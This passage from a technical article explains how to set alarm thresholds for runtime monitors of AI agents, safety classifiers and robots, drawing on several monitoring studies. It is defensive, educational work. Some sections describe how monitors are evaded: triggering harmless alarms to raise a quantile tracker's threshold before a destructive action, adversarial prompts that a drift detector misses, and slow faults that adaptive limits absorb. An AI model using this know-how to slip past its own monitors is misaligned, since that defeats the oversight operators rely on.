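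A harmless change in the scores can worsen CUSUM's performance more than designing it for the wrong fault. If normal memory use rose by half a standard deviation because the server had more users, CUSUM would raise a false alarm every 73 readings or so on average, instead of every 10,000. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation would reduce the average to about 2,800. For the single-score monitor, the same two rises would give averages of about 1,550 and 6,800. CUSUM adds up small deviations whatever their cause, so it needs a more accurate description of normal operation than a single-score threshold does.

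Veeravalli and Banerjee describe several methods for faults of unknown size. At each step, the generalised likelihood ratio test finds the starting time and size that best fit the data. It achieves the first-order law for every fault size, as if the owner had known the size in advance. However, it can't update a single running sum as CUSUM does, so it has to keep all past scores or use only a window of recent ones. A mixture test, which averages over possible sizes, has the same problem. The robust approach designs an ordinary CUSUM for the least favourable fault in a range, which in the bell-curve case would be the smallest shift worth detecting. This CUSUM is slower on large faults but easy to run, and with moderate false-alarm limits it can significantly outperform the generalised test.

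### Why repeated checks raise more false alarms

If a monitor runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate on new data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Including earlier data in each test makes this chance grow more slowly. For example, if the monitor applies a 5% test to the average of all scores so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance is about 19%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm still eventually becomes certain.

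If the number of checks is known in advance, the owner can divide the allowed false-alarm probability equally among them. With 30 checks and an overall limit of 5%, each check gets about 0.17%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, becomes very strict when a monitor checks every few seconds.

Anytime-valid tests avoid both problems. They keep a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's money:

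1. Start with 1 unit.
2. Before each score arrives, choose a bet that wins if the score looks faulty. The bet must have no expected profit in normal operation, and the gambler can't lose more than the money at hand.
3. Multiply the money by the result of each bet.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false alarm.

Ville's inequality guarantees that, in normal operation, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. With α at 5%, the alarm limit is 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were higher than 5%, a gambler who stopped there would have more than 20 × 5% = 1 unit on average, which is impossible without profitable bets. The guarantee holds however often the monitor checks and whenever it stops.

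Multiplying likelihood ratios is one such bet. It resembles CUSUM without the reset, so losses build up in a monitor that runs indefinitely. With an assumed shift of one standard deviation, 1,000 normal scores would lower the logarithm of the money by 500 on average, and recovering that loss after a fault of that size began would take about 1,000 more scores. Anytime-valid tests therefore suit work with a beginning and an end, such as an agent session or a robot's attempt at a task. CUSUM suits a server that runs for months, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

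### A limit that changes during an episode

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to robots and other control systems. A barrier certificate is a function that assigns each state a danger value, with unsafe states at 1 or more. If the value never rises on average as the system moves, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is no higher than the starting value. A function learned from data may be wrong, or conditions may change after deployment.

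The monitor bets that the danger value will rise. If recent changes add up to a fall, it bets nothing. Otherwise, it bets more when the rises have been consistent, and it gives new changes more weight than old ones. Because the monitor doesn't bet during falls, it keeps its wealth then, which partly solves the problem of losing wealth over long normal periods.

Cao and colleagues also vary the alarm limit to spread the allowance for false alarms differently over an episode of fixed length. They compare three settings, with α at 5% and episodes of 400 steps.

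| Setting | Limit at the start | Limit at the end | Highest possible false-alarm rate per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | about 1,100 | 20 | 5% |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 5% |
| Early-alarm | about 7 | 20 | 13.6% |

The patient setting keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first half of the episode below 0.7%, which suits a drone that wobbles harmlessly after takeoff. But the setting's limit is never below 20, so it can't detect any fault sooner than the constant setting, and its lower chance of early false alarms doesn't make it more sensitive later. The early-alarm setting detects some faults sooner but loses the 5% guarantee. The paper proves that if a limit drops below 20 at any step, the 5% guarantee can't hold for every possible evidence process.

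In simulations with a valid certificate, the false-alarm rates were well within these bounds. Across 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, the highest rate for any starting state was 0.1% with the patient setting, 0.9% with the constant one and 3.5% with the early-alarm one.

They then tested the early-alarm setting on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a pre-trained model that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and raised α to 10%, which with this setting means a bound of 27% per run. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When alarms triggered a protective stop, it left in 19 runs with the early-alarm setting, 40 with the constant limit and 65 with the patient one. No fault-free run triggered an alarm.

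Many of the remaining failures happened too quickly for this method to catch. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. Stopping also didn't help the robot complete more of the faulty runs. It completed 6.7% without the stop and 5.6% with it. An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but the system may still be safe. In one simulated system, 47% of runs triggered an alarm after the researchers added a disturbance, but none became unsafe.

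The guarantee covers each session separately. The assumed platform has 2,000 sessions a day, so a 5% limit per session allows up to 100 false alarms a day on average, which the reviewers could handle. An owner who wanted at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a day could divide the 5% by 2,000, which would raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 40,000. Because the evidence multiplies, the higher threshold would add only a modest delay. If a fault added 0.5 to the natural logarithm of the evidence per action, the higher threshold would take about 15 more actions to reach.

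### Detecting a change in a safety classifier's scores

A drift detector checks for any change in the distribution of scores, whereas the methods described so far check for movement in a direction that suggests a fault. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a drift detector on four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness.

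The detector keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares it with a fixed reference set of the same size from the start of the stream. It does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of the window at or below that score and the same share of the reference set. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. This accounts for repeated checking, because each stream contributes its maximum over all checks.

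The experiment had 800 cells, one for each combination of four classifiers, five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each cell had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts included paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and harmful requests with added text designed to fool a classifier.

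In 694 of the 800 cells (86.8%), the detector raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift, which Leong calls control-validated detection. The detector eventually raised an alarm in every cell, so the other 106 failed because of false alarms. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the 100-score window and 45.6 with the 200-score window. The delay ranged from about 24 prompts for one classifier on known jailbreaks to 94 for another on prompts that mixed languages, so a window and limit that suit one classifier may not suit another.

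These results come from constructed shifts. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones were mostly harmful, so the detector mainly responded to a sudden rise in the share of harmful prompts. The experiment doesn't show that it can detect a drop in a classifier's accuracy. In one of the five conditions, the software also cut off long prompts, so for two-thirds of them the classifiers received only harmless introductory text. This kind of detector can also miss a successful attack. In a small test with 22 prompts altered to fool one classifier, most got scores close to those of harmless prompts, and the detector monitoring that classifier's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

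The false-alarm rates in the main experiment were between 2% and 9.5% per 500-prompt stream, depending on the classifier. The true rates are probably higher, because some of the harmless prompts used to set the limit were also used to check it.

For one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong tested it on a mix of 3,768 harmless prompts from several sources, including ordinary chat, code and creative writing. After Leong recalibrated the limit on this mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. Real traffic could produce more false alarms, because the test left out every prompt that the classifier had scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

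Methods that accumulate evidence are better suited to detecting slow contamination. In a simulation where a small share of harmful prompts arrived steadily, the KS detector caught at least 80% of cases only when that share was 20% or higher. CUSUM reached the same detection rate at a 4% share, after about 930 prompts. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 prompts, while the KS detector took about 1,420 and caught only 55% of cases. The simulation used artificial scores and started each detector exactly when the contamination began, and the detectors had slightly different false-alarm rates.

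CUSUM's performance on mixed traffic is unknown. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run of the experiment, but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another. Leong did not reconcile these results and makes no claim for CUSUM on mixed traffic. The higher rate is plausible because CUSUM reacts strongly to small, harmless shifts.

Even a 4% share of harmful prompts is 400 times the base rate on the assumed platform. This kind of detector could detect a large increase in attacks there, but it would not replace the monitor that detects individual harmful actions.

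Leong also compared the KS detector with an anytime-valid betting test. With equal reference sets, the KS detector took an average of 27.5 prompts to detect a shift, compared with 35.7 for the betting test. An earlier version of the paper had found the betting test better on weak shifts, but had given it 500 reference scores and the KS detector only 100. The betting test's guarantee also has a weakness, because it assumes that the owner knows the true average of normal scores. In simulations with the true average, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8%. It was up to 4.5% when the average was estimated from 500 scores, and up to 2.2% with 2,000 scores.

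Another variant starts a new betting test at every step and keeps the latest 50 running, so that a long normal period can't use up all the money. With the same settings for every classifier, it had false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams. Its formal guarantee covers only 50 steps, however, and on two of the classifiers it detected just 57% to 77% of shifts. (The same paper studies language-model monitors that return no valid score when their token limit is too low, which is a separate kind of failure.)

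### Thirty days of daily batches

Many teams check for drift once a day on a batch of recent data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of such checks using census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. When there is no drift, every alarm is false. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm for three of the five detectors.

| Records per day | Population stability index | KS test | Classifier-based detector |
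|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved from the reference data. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm limit of 0.2. With a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. A fixed limit of 0.2 would therefore often raise false alarms on small batches. An owner could raise the limit for small batches, but would then miss smaller shifts.

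Singh then shifted the recorded ages gradually over ten days, with 200 records a day. For a shift of 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days, with the first alarm after 2 days on average. For a shift of 5 years, it raised an alarm on 30% of the drift days, with the first after 7.4 days on average. The index was slightly better on the small shift and slightly worse on the large one. Maximum mean discrepancy, a detector that compares all features together, had few false alarms but detected none of the shifts.

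The study applied the Bonferroni correction across features, not across days, and its evidence on the correction's effect is unclear. The text reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms and made the detectors less sensitive. But the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it at every batch size, and they give no detection rates with it. The software may already have applied a correction, which could explain the identical counts. A single test at 5% should raise a false alarm on 1.5 days out of 30, and 14 separate tests should do so on about half of all days, but the supposedly uncorrected KS test did so on 0.4 days or fewer. The paper also gives the corrected limit as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.

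The daily batches also came from the same data as the reference set. Real batches differ between weekdays and weekends or from one customer to the next, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in practice than in the table.

### Choosing a window length

A short window gives a noisy average and misses small shifts, while a long one mixes new scores with old ones and so detects large shifts later. The owner should start from the smallest shift that matters, because it determines how many scores the monitor must average.

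Suppose the monitor averages the last w scores and allows a 0.01% chance of a false alarm at each check. For bell-curve scores, the limit on the average is 3.72/√w standard deviations. To have a 90% chance of detecting a shift once the window contains only faulty scores, the window has to be about

w = (5 / shift)².

This gives 25 scores for a shift of one standard deviation, 100 for half a standard deviation, and 2,500 for a tenth. For a shift of three standard deviations, three scores are enough.

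A window that is too long delays the alarm. When scores shift by one standard deviation, the average of a 25-score window typically crosses its limit after about 19 faulty scores, and the average of a 100-score window after about 37. The delay grows with the square root of the window length, so doubling the window adds about 40% to the delay. In Leong's experiment, which used a different statistic and larger shifts, doubling the window added only about 15%.

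The window also has to fit within the delay limit. In the earlier example of an agent that collects customer records, the alarm had to come within 18 minutes. If the agent takes two actions a minute, the monitor gets 36 scores in that time, and the smallest shift it can reliably detect is 5/√36, or 0.83 standard deviations. If the expected fault shifts the scores by less than that, no window within the limit will detect it reliably. The owner then needs a better score or a faster response, which would leave more time for detection.

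Separate batches are slower than a sliding window of the same size. If a fault starts shortly after a batch begins, normal scores dilute that batch, and the first batch with only faulty scores may not be complete until almost two batch lengths after the fault starts. Collecting a large enough batch can also take days. The population stability index with its usual limit needs at least 200 records, which takes four days at 50 records a day.

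When faults of very different sizes are possible, the monitor can use several windows at once, such as windows of 3, 25 and 2,500 scores, each with a third of the false-alarm allowance. The limit on the average of a window of w scores would then rise from 3.72/√w to 3.99/√w, and each window would have to be only about 11% longer to keep the same chance of detection. CUSUM doesn't require choosing a window, because it effectively starts a new one whenever its sum returns to zero, but the monitor's owner still has to choose the smallest shift worth detecting.

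These formulas assume that scores are independent and follow a bell curve, so they give only a starting point. To set the final limit, the owner can run the complete monitor on recorded harmless streams, each as long as the period the false-alarm target covers, and apply the rank rule to the highest value in each stream. The 97th percentile of 50 streams, as in Leong's study, depends on only the two highest values, so it is imprecise.

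A larger reference set can improve detection more than a longer window. In one of Leong's tests, harmful prompts rose gradually to 30% of the stream. The KS detector found the change in 4 of 10 streams when it had 100 reference scores and in all 10 when it had 500. The extra reference scores come from past operation, so adding them does not delay the alarm.

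## Letting the threshold adapt to the incoming data

An adaptive threshold is an alarm limit that a rule updates from the incoming data. The owner doesn't have to recalibrate it whenever scores for harmless activity change, for example when shell commands become a larger share of the platform's traffic. But the rule also responds to faults, and if a fault raises the threshold, the monitor can fail to flag that fault.

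### Limits from a rolling mean and deviation

The simplest adaptive threshold uses the mean and standard deviation of recent scores. A server's monitor might keep the last 60 memory readings, one a minute, and raise an alarm when the next reading is more than three standard deviations above their mean. If normal memory use rises because the server has more users, the threshold adjusts within an hour.

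A sudden fault also moves the limit. Suppose normal readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises them by 5. The first faulty readings are well above the limit of 3, but they enter the window and increase its mean and standard deviation. After four of them, the limit is about 5.1, which is higher than the average faulty reading. When half the window is faulty, the limit is about 10.6, so the owner gets a handful of alarms in the first few minutes and almost none after that.

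A slow fault may cause hardly any extra alarms. If a leak adds 0.01 standard deviations a minute, the window's mean lags the current level by at most about 0.3 standard deviations. The monitor then raises about four alarms a day instead of two, even though memory use is 14 standard deviations above normal after one day.

The owner could leave flagged readings out of the window so that a sudden fault wouldn't raise the limit. But after a harmless jump of the same size, the monitor would flag nearly every reading for hours, because few new readings would enter the window.

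### The quantile tracker

Three standard deviations give different alarm rates for distributions of different shapes, so a rolling limit doesn't control how many alarms people receive. The quantile tracker controls this number directly. After each score, it updates the threshold q:

q(t+1) = q(t) + gain × (alarm(t) − target).

Here alarm(t) is 1 if the score triggered an alarm and 0 otherwise, the target is the desired share of scores that trigger one, and the gain sets how far the threshold moves after each score. With a target of 10% and a gain of 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each score without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes nine scores without an alarm to offset one alarm, so the threshold settles where about one score in ten exceeds it.

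Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, prove that the tracker meets its target in the long run if the scores stay within some range. When we add up the updates over T scores, all the thresholds in between cancel:

q(T+1) − q(1) = gain × (number of alarms − target × T).

Dividing both sides by gain × T gives

alarm rate − target = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (gain × T).

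The right-hand side shrinks over time as long as the threshold stays bounded, which it does if scores lie between 0 and 1. When the threshold is above 1, no score triggers an alarm, so the threshold falls. When it is below 0, every score triggers an alarm, so it rises. The threshold therefore never ends up more than 1 + gain from where it started, and the alarm rate is within (1 + gain)/(gain × T) of the target. With a gain of 0.05, this bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 scores and 0.0021 percentage points after a million.

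This calculation requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the scores or the scores have nothing to do with harm.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced an earlier version of the method, which applies the same update to a percentile and uses the past score at that percentile as the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that adaptive conformal inference is a special case of the tracker. But several alarms in quick succession can push the percentile past 100%, which makes the threshold infinite. With a 10% target and a gain of 0.05, three consecutive alarms raise the percentile from 90% to 103.5%. The monitor then can't raise an alarm for about the next seven scores, however high they are.

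This kind of updating can be worthwhile even when the changes in the data are harmless. *Green SARC* (2026), a study of cost limits for AI agents, set an upper limit using short conversations and applied it to long ones. The limit should have held 90% of the time but held 98.8%, so it was much too loose. Adaptive conformal inference with a gain of 0.02 lowered this to 90.0%.

### Correct alarms use up the target too

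The tracker's target covers all alarms, both correct and false. Suppose the assumed platform uses a target of 0.1% and a gain of 0.05. It will get between about 980 and 1,020 alarms a day, which suits reviewers who can read 1,000. If an attack raises the number of harmful actions from 100 to 2,000 a day, the limit is still about 1,020 alarms. At least 980 harmful actions would go unflagged, even if the monitor scored every harmful action higher than every harmless one. On a day with no harmful actions, the reviewers would still get about 1,000 alarms.

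The gain also needs to suit the target. On the platform, each alarm would raise the threshold by almost 0.05, while each quiet action would lower it by only 0.00005. Four false alarms could lift the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, and bringing it back down would take about 4,000 quiet actions, or six minutes of traffic. An attacker who knew this could trigger a few alarms with harmless commands and then delete the remote branches, as in the first section's example, because that action scored 0.83, below the raised threshold. With a gain of 0.001, the same rise would take about 200 alarms, but the guarantee for a single day would then allow anything from 0 to about 2,000 alarms.

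Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the gain to a tenth of the highest recent score. They warn that a very high gain makes the limits volatile and that a very low one may not keep up with rapid changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, also covers gains that shrink over time, but suggests a constant gain when scores vary a lot. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) proposes combining several trackers with different settings, because a fast one may oscillate after a change while a slow one stays off target for a long time.

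### Limits that follow the phase of a task

Some harmless changes are predictable. Suppose a nightly backup raises a server's memory use by four standard deviations for an hour. A constant threshold would have to be about seven standard deviations to avoid false alarms during the backup, so it would miss an afternoon fault that raises memory use by five. A threshold of seven during the backup and three at other times would catch that fault.

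With a 10% target and a gain of 0.05, a quantile tracker would raise about 50 false alarms during each backup, and its threshold would then take about seven hours to come back down. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a second model that forecasts the next score, so that the threshold can move before a predictable change. They tested this on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, using a score forecast that included the daily pattern. The prediction ranges followed demand much more closely than those from adaptive conformal inference. The researchers expect gains this large only when the original demand forecast is imperfect, as it was here.

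Robot tasks also have phases, such as reaching for an object and then lifting it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* sets a separate limit for each time step in four stages:

1. Collect successful runs and extend the shorter ones to a common length by repeating their final score.
2. Use one group of runs to estimate the normal score at each step.
3. Use the other group to decide how far above normal the limit should be.
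4. In operation, raise an alarm at the first step where the score reaches the limit.

If new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, the share of them with any false alarm stays below the chosen level. Because the thresholds depend on time and not on recent scores, a slow fault cannot shift them, but they also cannot adjust when normal behaviour changes from one week to the next.

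### How many alarms a fault produces

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) uses the summation above to calculate how many alarms the quantile tracker raises on a fault. Suppose a fault suddenly raises every score by d and then persists. Alarms become more frequent until the threshold has also risen by d, after which scores exceed it as often as before. Raising the threshold by an extra d takes d/gain extra alarms, so the fault produces only that many, however long it lasts.

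With a gain of 0.05, a step of four standard deviations produces 4/0.05 = 80 extra alarms. In simulations with steps of 0.5 to 3 standard deviations, the count matched the formula exactly in every run. For steps that aren't a multiple of the gain, the count can differ from the formula by up to one alarm.

A slow fault produces its alarms at a low rate. If scores rise by c per reading, the threshold has to rise by c per reading to keep up. By the update rule, this happens when

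alarm rate = target + c/gain.

With a target alarm rate of 10% and a gain of 0.05, a fault that adds 0.001 standard deviations per reading increases the alarm rate from 10% to 12%. The rate stays at 12% whether the fault has added one standard deviation in total or fifty. The threshold falls behind only when the rise reaches gain × (1 − target), here 0.045 standard deviations per reading, and the alarm rate then approaches 100%.

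Atarmla plotted one fault of each kind, with the alarm rate averaged over a moving window.

| Fault | Total rise, in standard deviations | Extra alarms in total | Highest windowed alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden step | 4 | 80 | 26% |
| Slow ramp | 8 | 160 | 14% |

The ramp was twice as large and produced twice as many extra alarms, but they were so spread out that the alarm rate stayed close to its 10% target.

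A target of 10% is high, and slow faults are easier to notice at lower targets because the extra alarms stand out more. With a target of 0.1%, the server's monitor would normally raise 1.4 alarms a day, and the same rise of 0.001 per minute would increase this to about 30. A leak would have to be far slower to be hard to notice. One that took almost four months to add eight standard deviations would only double the daily alarms, from 1.4 to 2.9.

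Lowering the gain from 0.05 to 0.01 would increase the number of extra alarms after a four-deviation fault from 80 to 400, but it would also increase the number of false alarms after a harmless change of the same size by the same amount. These results are exact for independent noise, but the noise in real scores is rarely independent, and Atarmla tested them only on simulated scores.

### Finding slow faults in the alarm rate

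The owner can run a second detector on the tracker's alarm rate. The summation shows that the number of extra alarms in any window equals the change in the threshold divided by the gain. In normal operation the threshold barely moves, so the alarm rate over a long window varies much less than it would if alarms were independent. The rate's standard deviation over 800 readings was 0.4 percentage points in Atarmla's simulations, compared with 1.06 for independent alarms.

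An owner who assumes independence will therefore set the second detector's limit too high. Atarmla compared a limit of 13.2%, based on that assumption, with one of 12.0%, based on the correct formula. Neither gave a false alarm in 40 fault-free runs. For a slow fault that raised the average alarm rate by 1.6 percentage points, the higher limit caught 12% of cases and the lower limit caught all of them.

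The owner can also watch the threshold itself. With a gain of 0.05 and a 10% target, it normally varies with a standard deviation of only 0.11. If it has moved by a full unit since the monitor was installed, the scores have almost certainly changed, whether quickly or slowly. The owner cannot tell from the threshold alone whether the cause was harmless.

### Why tolerating drift hides some faults from any detector

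No other update rule fully solves this problem. Atarmla proves that if a monitor must tolerate certain harmless drifts, some faults will be invisible to it. Suppose the owner expects memory use to drift up or down by as much as 0.5 standard deviations a day as customers come and go. The owner also wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm under any such drift. Now compare two servers:

- The first has no fault, and new customers raise its memory use by 0.5 a day.
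- The second is losing customers, which lowers its memory use by 0.5 a day, but a leak raises it by 1 a day.

Readings on both servers rise by 0.5 a day, with the same random noise around them, so no calculation on the readings can tell the servers apart. The monitor is allowed to raise an alarm on the first server at most 5% of the time, so it will catch the leak on the second at most 5% of the time. Waiting longer doesn't help, however large the leak becomes. In general, a monitor that must tolerate drifts up to some speed can miss faults up to twice that speed. The proof covers every detector, including the anytime-valid tests from the previous section.

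This is a worst-case result, because the leak of 1 a day stays hidden only when a harmless drift cancels half of it. If the number of customers were steady, the readings would rise by 1 a day, faster than any drift the owner expects, and a monitor might detect the leak. A leak of 0.5 a day or less would still stay hidden because it looks like ordinary growth. An owner who knows that customers rarely leave can also do better than the worst case.

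The proof applies only to detectors that use this one stream of readings. A count of active customers would tell the two servers apart.

An owner may also tolerate more drift than intended. If the owner treats any alarm rate between 10% and 12% as normal and the tracker has a gain of 0.05, a steady rise of 0.001 standard deviations per reading will look normal. With one reading a minute, that is 1.4 standard deviations a day.

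### Updating only when nothing went wrong

If the owner learns which alarms were false, the tracker can count only those toward its target. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Its monitor updates the threshold only after a successful run, because an alarm can be false only if the run succeeds. The monitor uses the tracker's update rule, but with the run's highest score in place of a single score.

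They compared this rule with updating after every run, using simulated tasks with changes such as dimmer light or a moved camera. The target was 10%.

| Threshold updates after | False alarms among successful runs | Failed runs flagged by their end |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 8.2% | 94.1% |
| Every run | 0.5% | 29.4% |

When every run counts toward the 10% alarm allowance, alarms on failed runs use up most of it, so the threshold rises until few failures exceed it. The second row fits this explanation. If a third of runs fail, flagging 29.4% of them and 0.5% of the rest gives an overall alarm rate of about 10%.

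The 94.1% figure is weaker evidence that the monitor is good, because every failure in these simulations lasted until the time limit. A simple timer could have flagged all of them with about 10% false alarms. Early detection is harder. On a separate set of longer tasks, the monitor flagged 48% of failing runs before the point at which the task's fastest successful run finished, compared with 39% for the same monitor without updates.

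The false-alarm rate averaged between 8.2% and 8.9% across six sets of tasks, but rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for real robots because they had too few calibration runs to set a 10% threshold. The method also requires the outcome of each run, which the owner can't learn if an alarm stops the robot.

Moving the threshold also can't fix a score that no longer separates failures from successes. On recordings of real robots, the frozen monitor gave failed runs higher scores than successful ones in 62% of comparisons on its original task, but in only 54% after a change of task or robot model. Random scores would give 50%. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also refit the last layer of the monitor's network after each run, which raised the result after a change from 54% to 66% but lowered the result on the original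 task from 62% to 56%.

On the assumed platform, reviewers check only flagged actions, but the owner can approximate this rule. Nearly all unflagged actions are harmless, so the tracker can treat them all as harmless and skip the update whenever reviewers confirm that an alarm was correct. An attack would then no longer raise the threshold. Total alarms would rise with the number of attacks, so the owner would need a plan for days when alarms exceed the review budget.

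### Detectors on classifiers that update themselves

A similar problem arises when the monitored system adapts. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that learn from each new labelled example. An outside monitor applies a cumulative test such as CUSUM to their errors to detect a change in the data. If the classifier corrects itself quickly, its errors return to normal before the monitor has gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

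The main example is an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that updates continuously and replaces any tree whose errors increase. If a change raises the error rate by 50 percentage points, the monitor's sum grows by about 0.5 per prediction and would reach a limit of 25 after about 50 predictions. In the simulations, the forest usually recovered sooner, and the sum peaked at about 19 on average.

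The monitor therefore missed very large changes more often than medium-sized ones. With a limit of 25, it detected 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50 points. It also missed every change of less than 11 points, because the signal was too weak.

Routine updates to existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.7%. Yet with a limit of 50 and a 33-point rise in errors, blocking all replacements increased the number of changes the monitor detected from 0 to 49 out of 100.

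On simulated financial data, a cumulative test detected none of 1,080 changes when it monitored an adaptive forest. It detected 932 when it monitored a single decision tree with no mechanism for responding to change, and 913 when it monitored a forest with no such mechanism. But in a separate test with the most severe change, replacing the adaptive forest with the non-adaptive one lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points. ADWIN, a detector that compares the average error in older and newer parts of a window, found 1,063 of the 1,080 changes while monitoring the adaptive forest.

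A lower limit on the cumulative test can also work, within a narrow range. When changes raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points, a limit of about 22 caught most of them with acceptable false alarms. For rises of less than 12 points, no limit caught most changes while keeping false alarms acceptable. On one real dataset with a higher normal error rate, the forest replaced trees unnecessarily, the new trees made more errors, and the monitor raised 86 alarms for a single real change.

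A missed change matters little here if the owner wanted the alarm only to know when to retrain the classifier, because the classifier has already retrained itself. The owner still needs the alarm to learn that attackers have changed their methods. The experiments also assume that the correct label arrives before the next prediction, which is rare for agent monitors.

### Keeping a frozen reference

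A drift detector can also adapt to the change it is supposed to detect. Some detectors rank each new score among all the scores so far. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that scores from after a change then become part of the comparison set, so later scores look more and more typical and the evidence weakens. Using a fixed reference sample prevents this, which is why Leong froze the reference scores. A smaller problem remains, because every comparison then shares the same sampling error. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) develops a test that accounts for this error.

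An owner can run an adaptive threshold and a frozen one on the same scores. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) tested both on a system that answers multiple-choice questions by returning a set of likely answers, and they changed the subject of the questions partway through. The target miss rate, meaning the share of sets without the correct answer, was 10%.

| New subject | Miss rate, adaptive threshold | Miss rate, frozen threshold | Alarm based on the frozen threshold |
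|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.1% | 12.6% | No |
| Business | 9.7% | 6.7% | No |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 23.6% | Yes |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 48.6% | Yes |

On philosophy questions, the adaptive threshold kept the miss rate near 10% by returning almost nine of the ten possible answers, which is too many to be useful. The system had become much worse, but this was visible only in the frozen threshold's miss rate. An alarm based on that rate fired in every run for the two harmful changes and did not fire for the change to business questions, which caused no extra misses. Distinguishing the changes this way requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, a detector can only test whether the scores have changed, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that such tests do not in general separate harmful changes from harmless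 ones.

The owner can keep the original limit alongside the adaptive one and record how often scores exceed it. Suppose the tracker has a target alarm rate of 10% and a leak raises scores by 0.001 standard deviations per reading. After 2,000 readings, the tracker's alarm rate is still about 12%, but 76% of scores exceed the original limit. Someone then has to find the cause. If it is harmless, the owner can make the current scores the new reference. If not, the owner can restore the old threshold while engineers fix the fault.

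The owner can also limit how far the threshold may move without approval. Once the threshold reaches that limit, it acts as a fixed threshold, so a growing fault produces more and more alarms. However, a harmless change in the data that would require moving the threshold past the limit will also raise the alarm rate above its target.

The choice between adapting and freezing depends mainly on how quickly faults and harmless changes develop.

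| Situation | Suitable threshold |
|---|---|
| Normal scores drift slowly and faults are sudden | Adaptive, with someone assigned to respond to the first burst of alarms |
| Normal scores follow a daily cycle or the steps of a task | A separate limit for each phase |
| Faults develop slowly, as with memory leaks or sensor wear | Frozen, or adaptive with a frozen reference |
| Attackers can influence the scores | Frozen, or adaptive within a narrow range |
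| The owner soon learns which alarms were false | Adaptive, updated only on harmless items |
| The owner releases a new model | Recalibrated on the new model's scores |

Dubey and Huo tested the last case by replacing a model with a weaker one. The miss rate stayed at 8.9% when the threshold was calibrated on the new model's scores, but rose to 15.4% when it was calibrated on the old model's.

A fixed baseline doesn't catch every slow fault. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually distorted the sensor readings of four simulated walking robots. A model predicted each next reading, and its errors were compared with a baseline from before the distortion. Detection rose sharply from almost 0% to almost 100% as the distortion got faster. Hong's baseline was fixed, although Atarmla cites the study as an example of an adaptive monitor absorbing slow change. Each run had only 700 steps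 after the distortion began, so the slowest distortions may have stayed too small to detect.

The detectors missed distortions that swung back and forth, whatever their strength, because these barely changed the prediction error, so no threshold on that score could have caught them. One robot, a one-legged hopper, fell an average of 25 steps after a moderately fast distortion began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper was unusually fragile, since about half of its runs ended in a fall even with almost no distortion.

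## Setting thresholds on several metrics at once

Most monitors track more than one metric. A server reports memory use, request counts and error rates, and an agent's log contains the number of tool calls, output length and cost. The owner can set a separate limit on each metric or a single limit, called a multivariate threshold, on a combination of them.

### Separate limits

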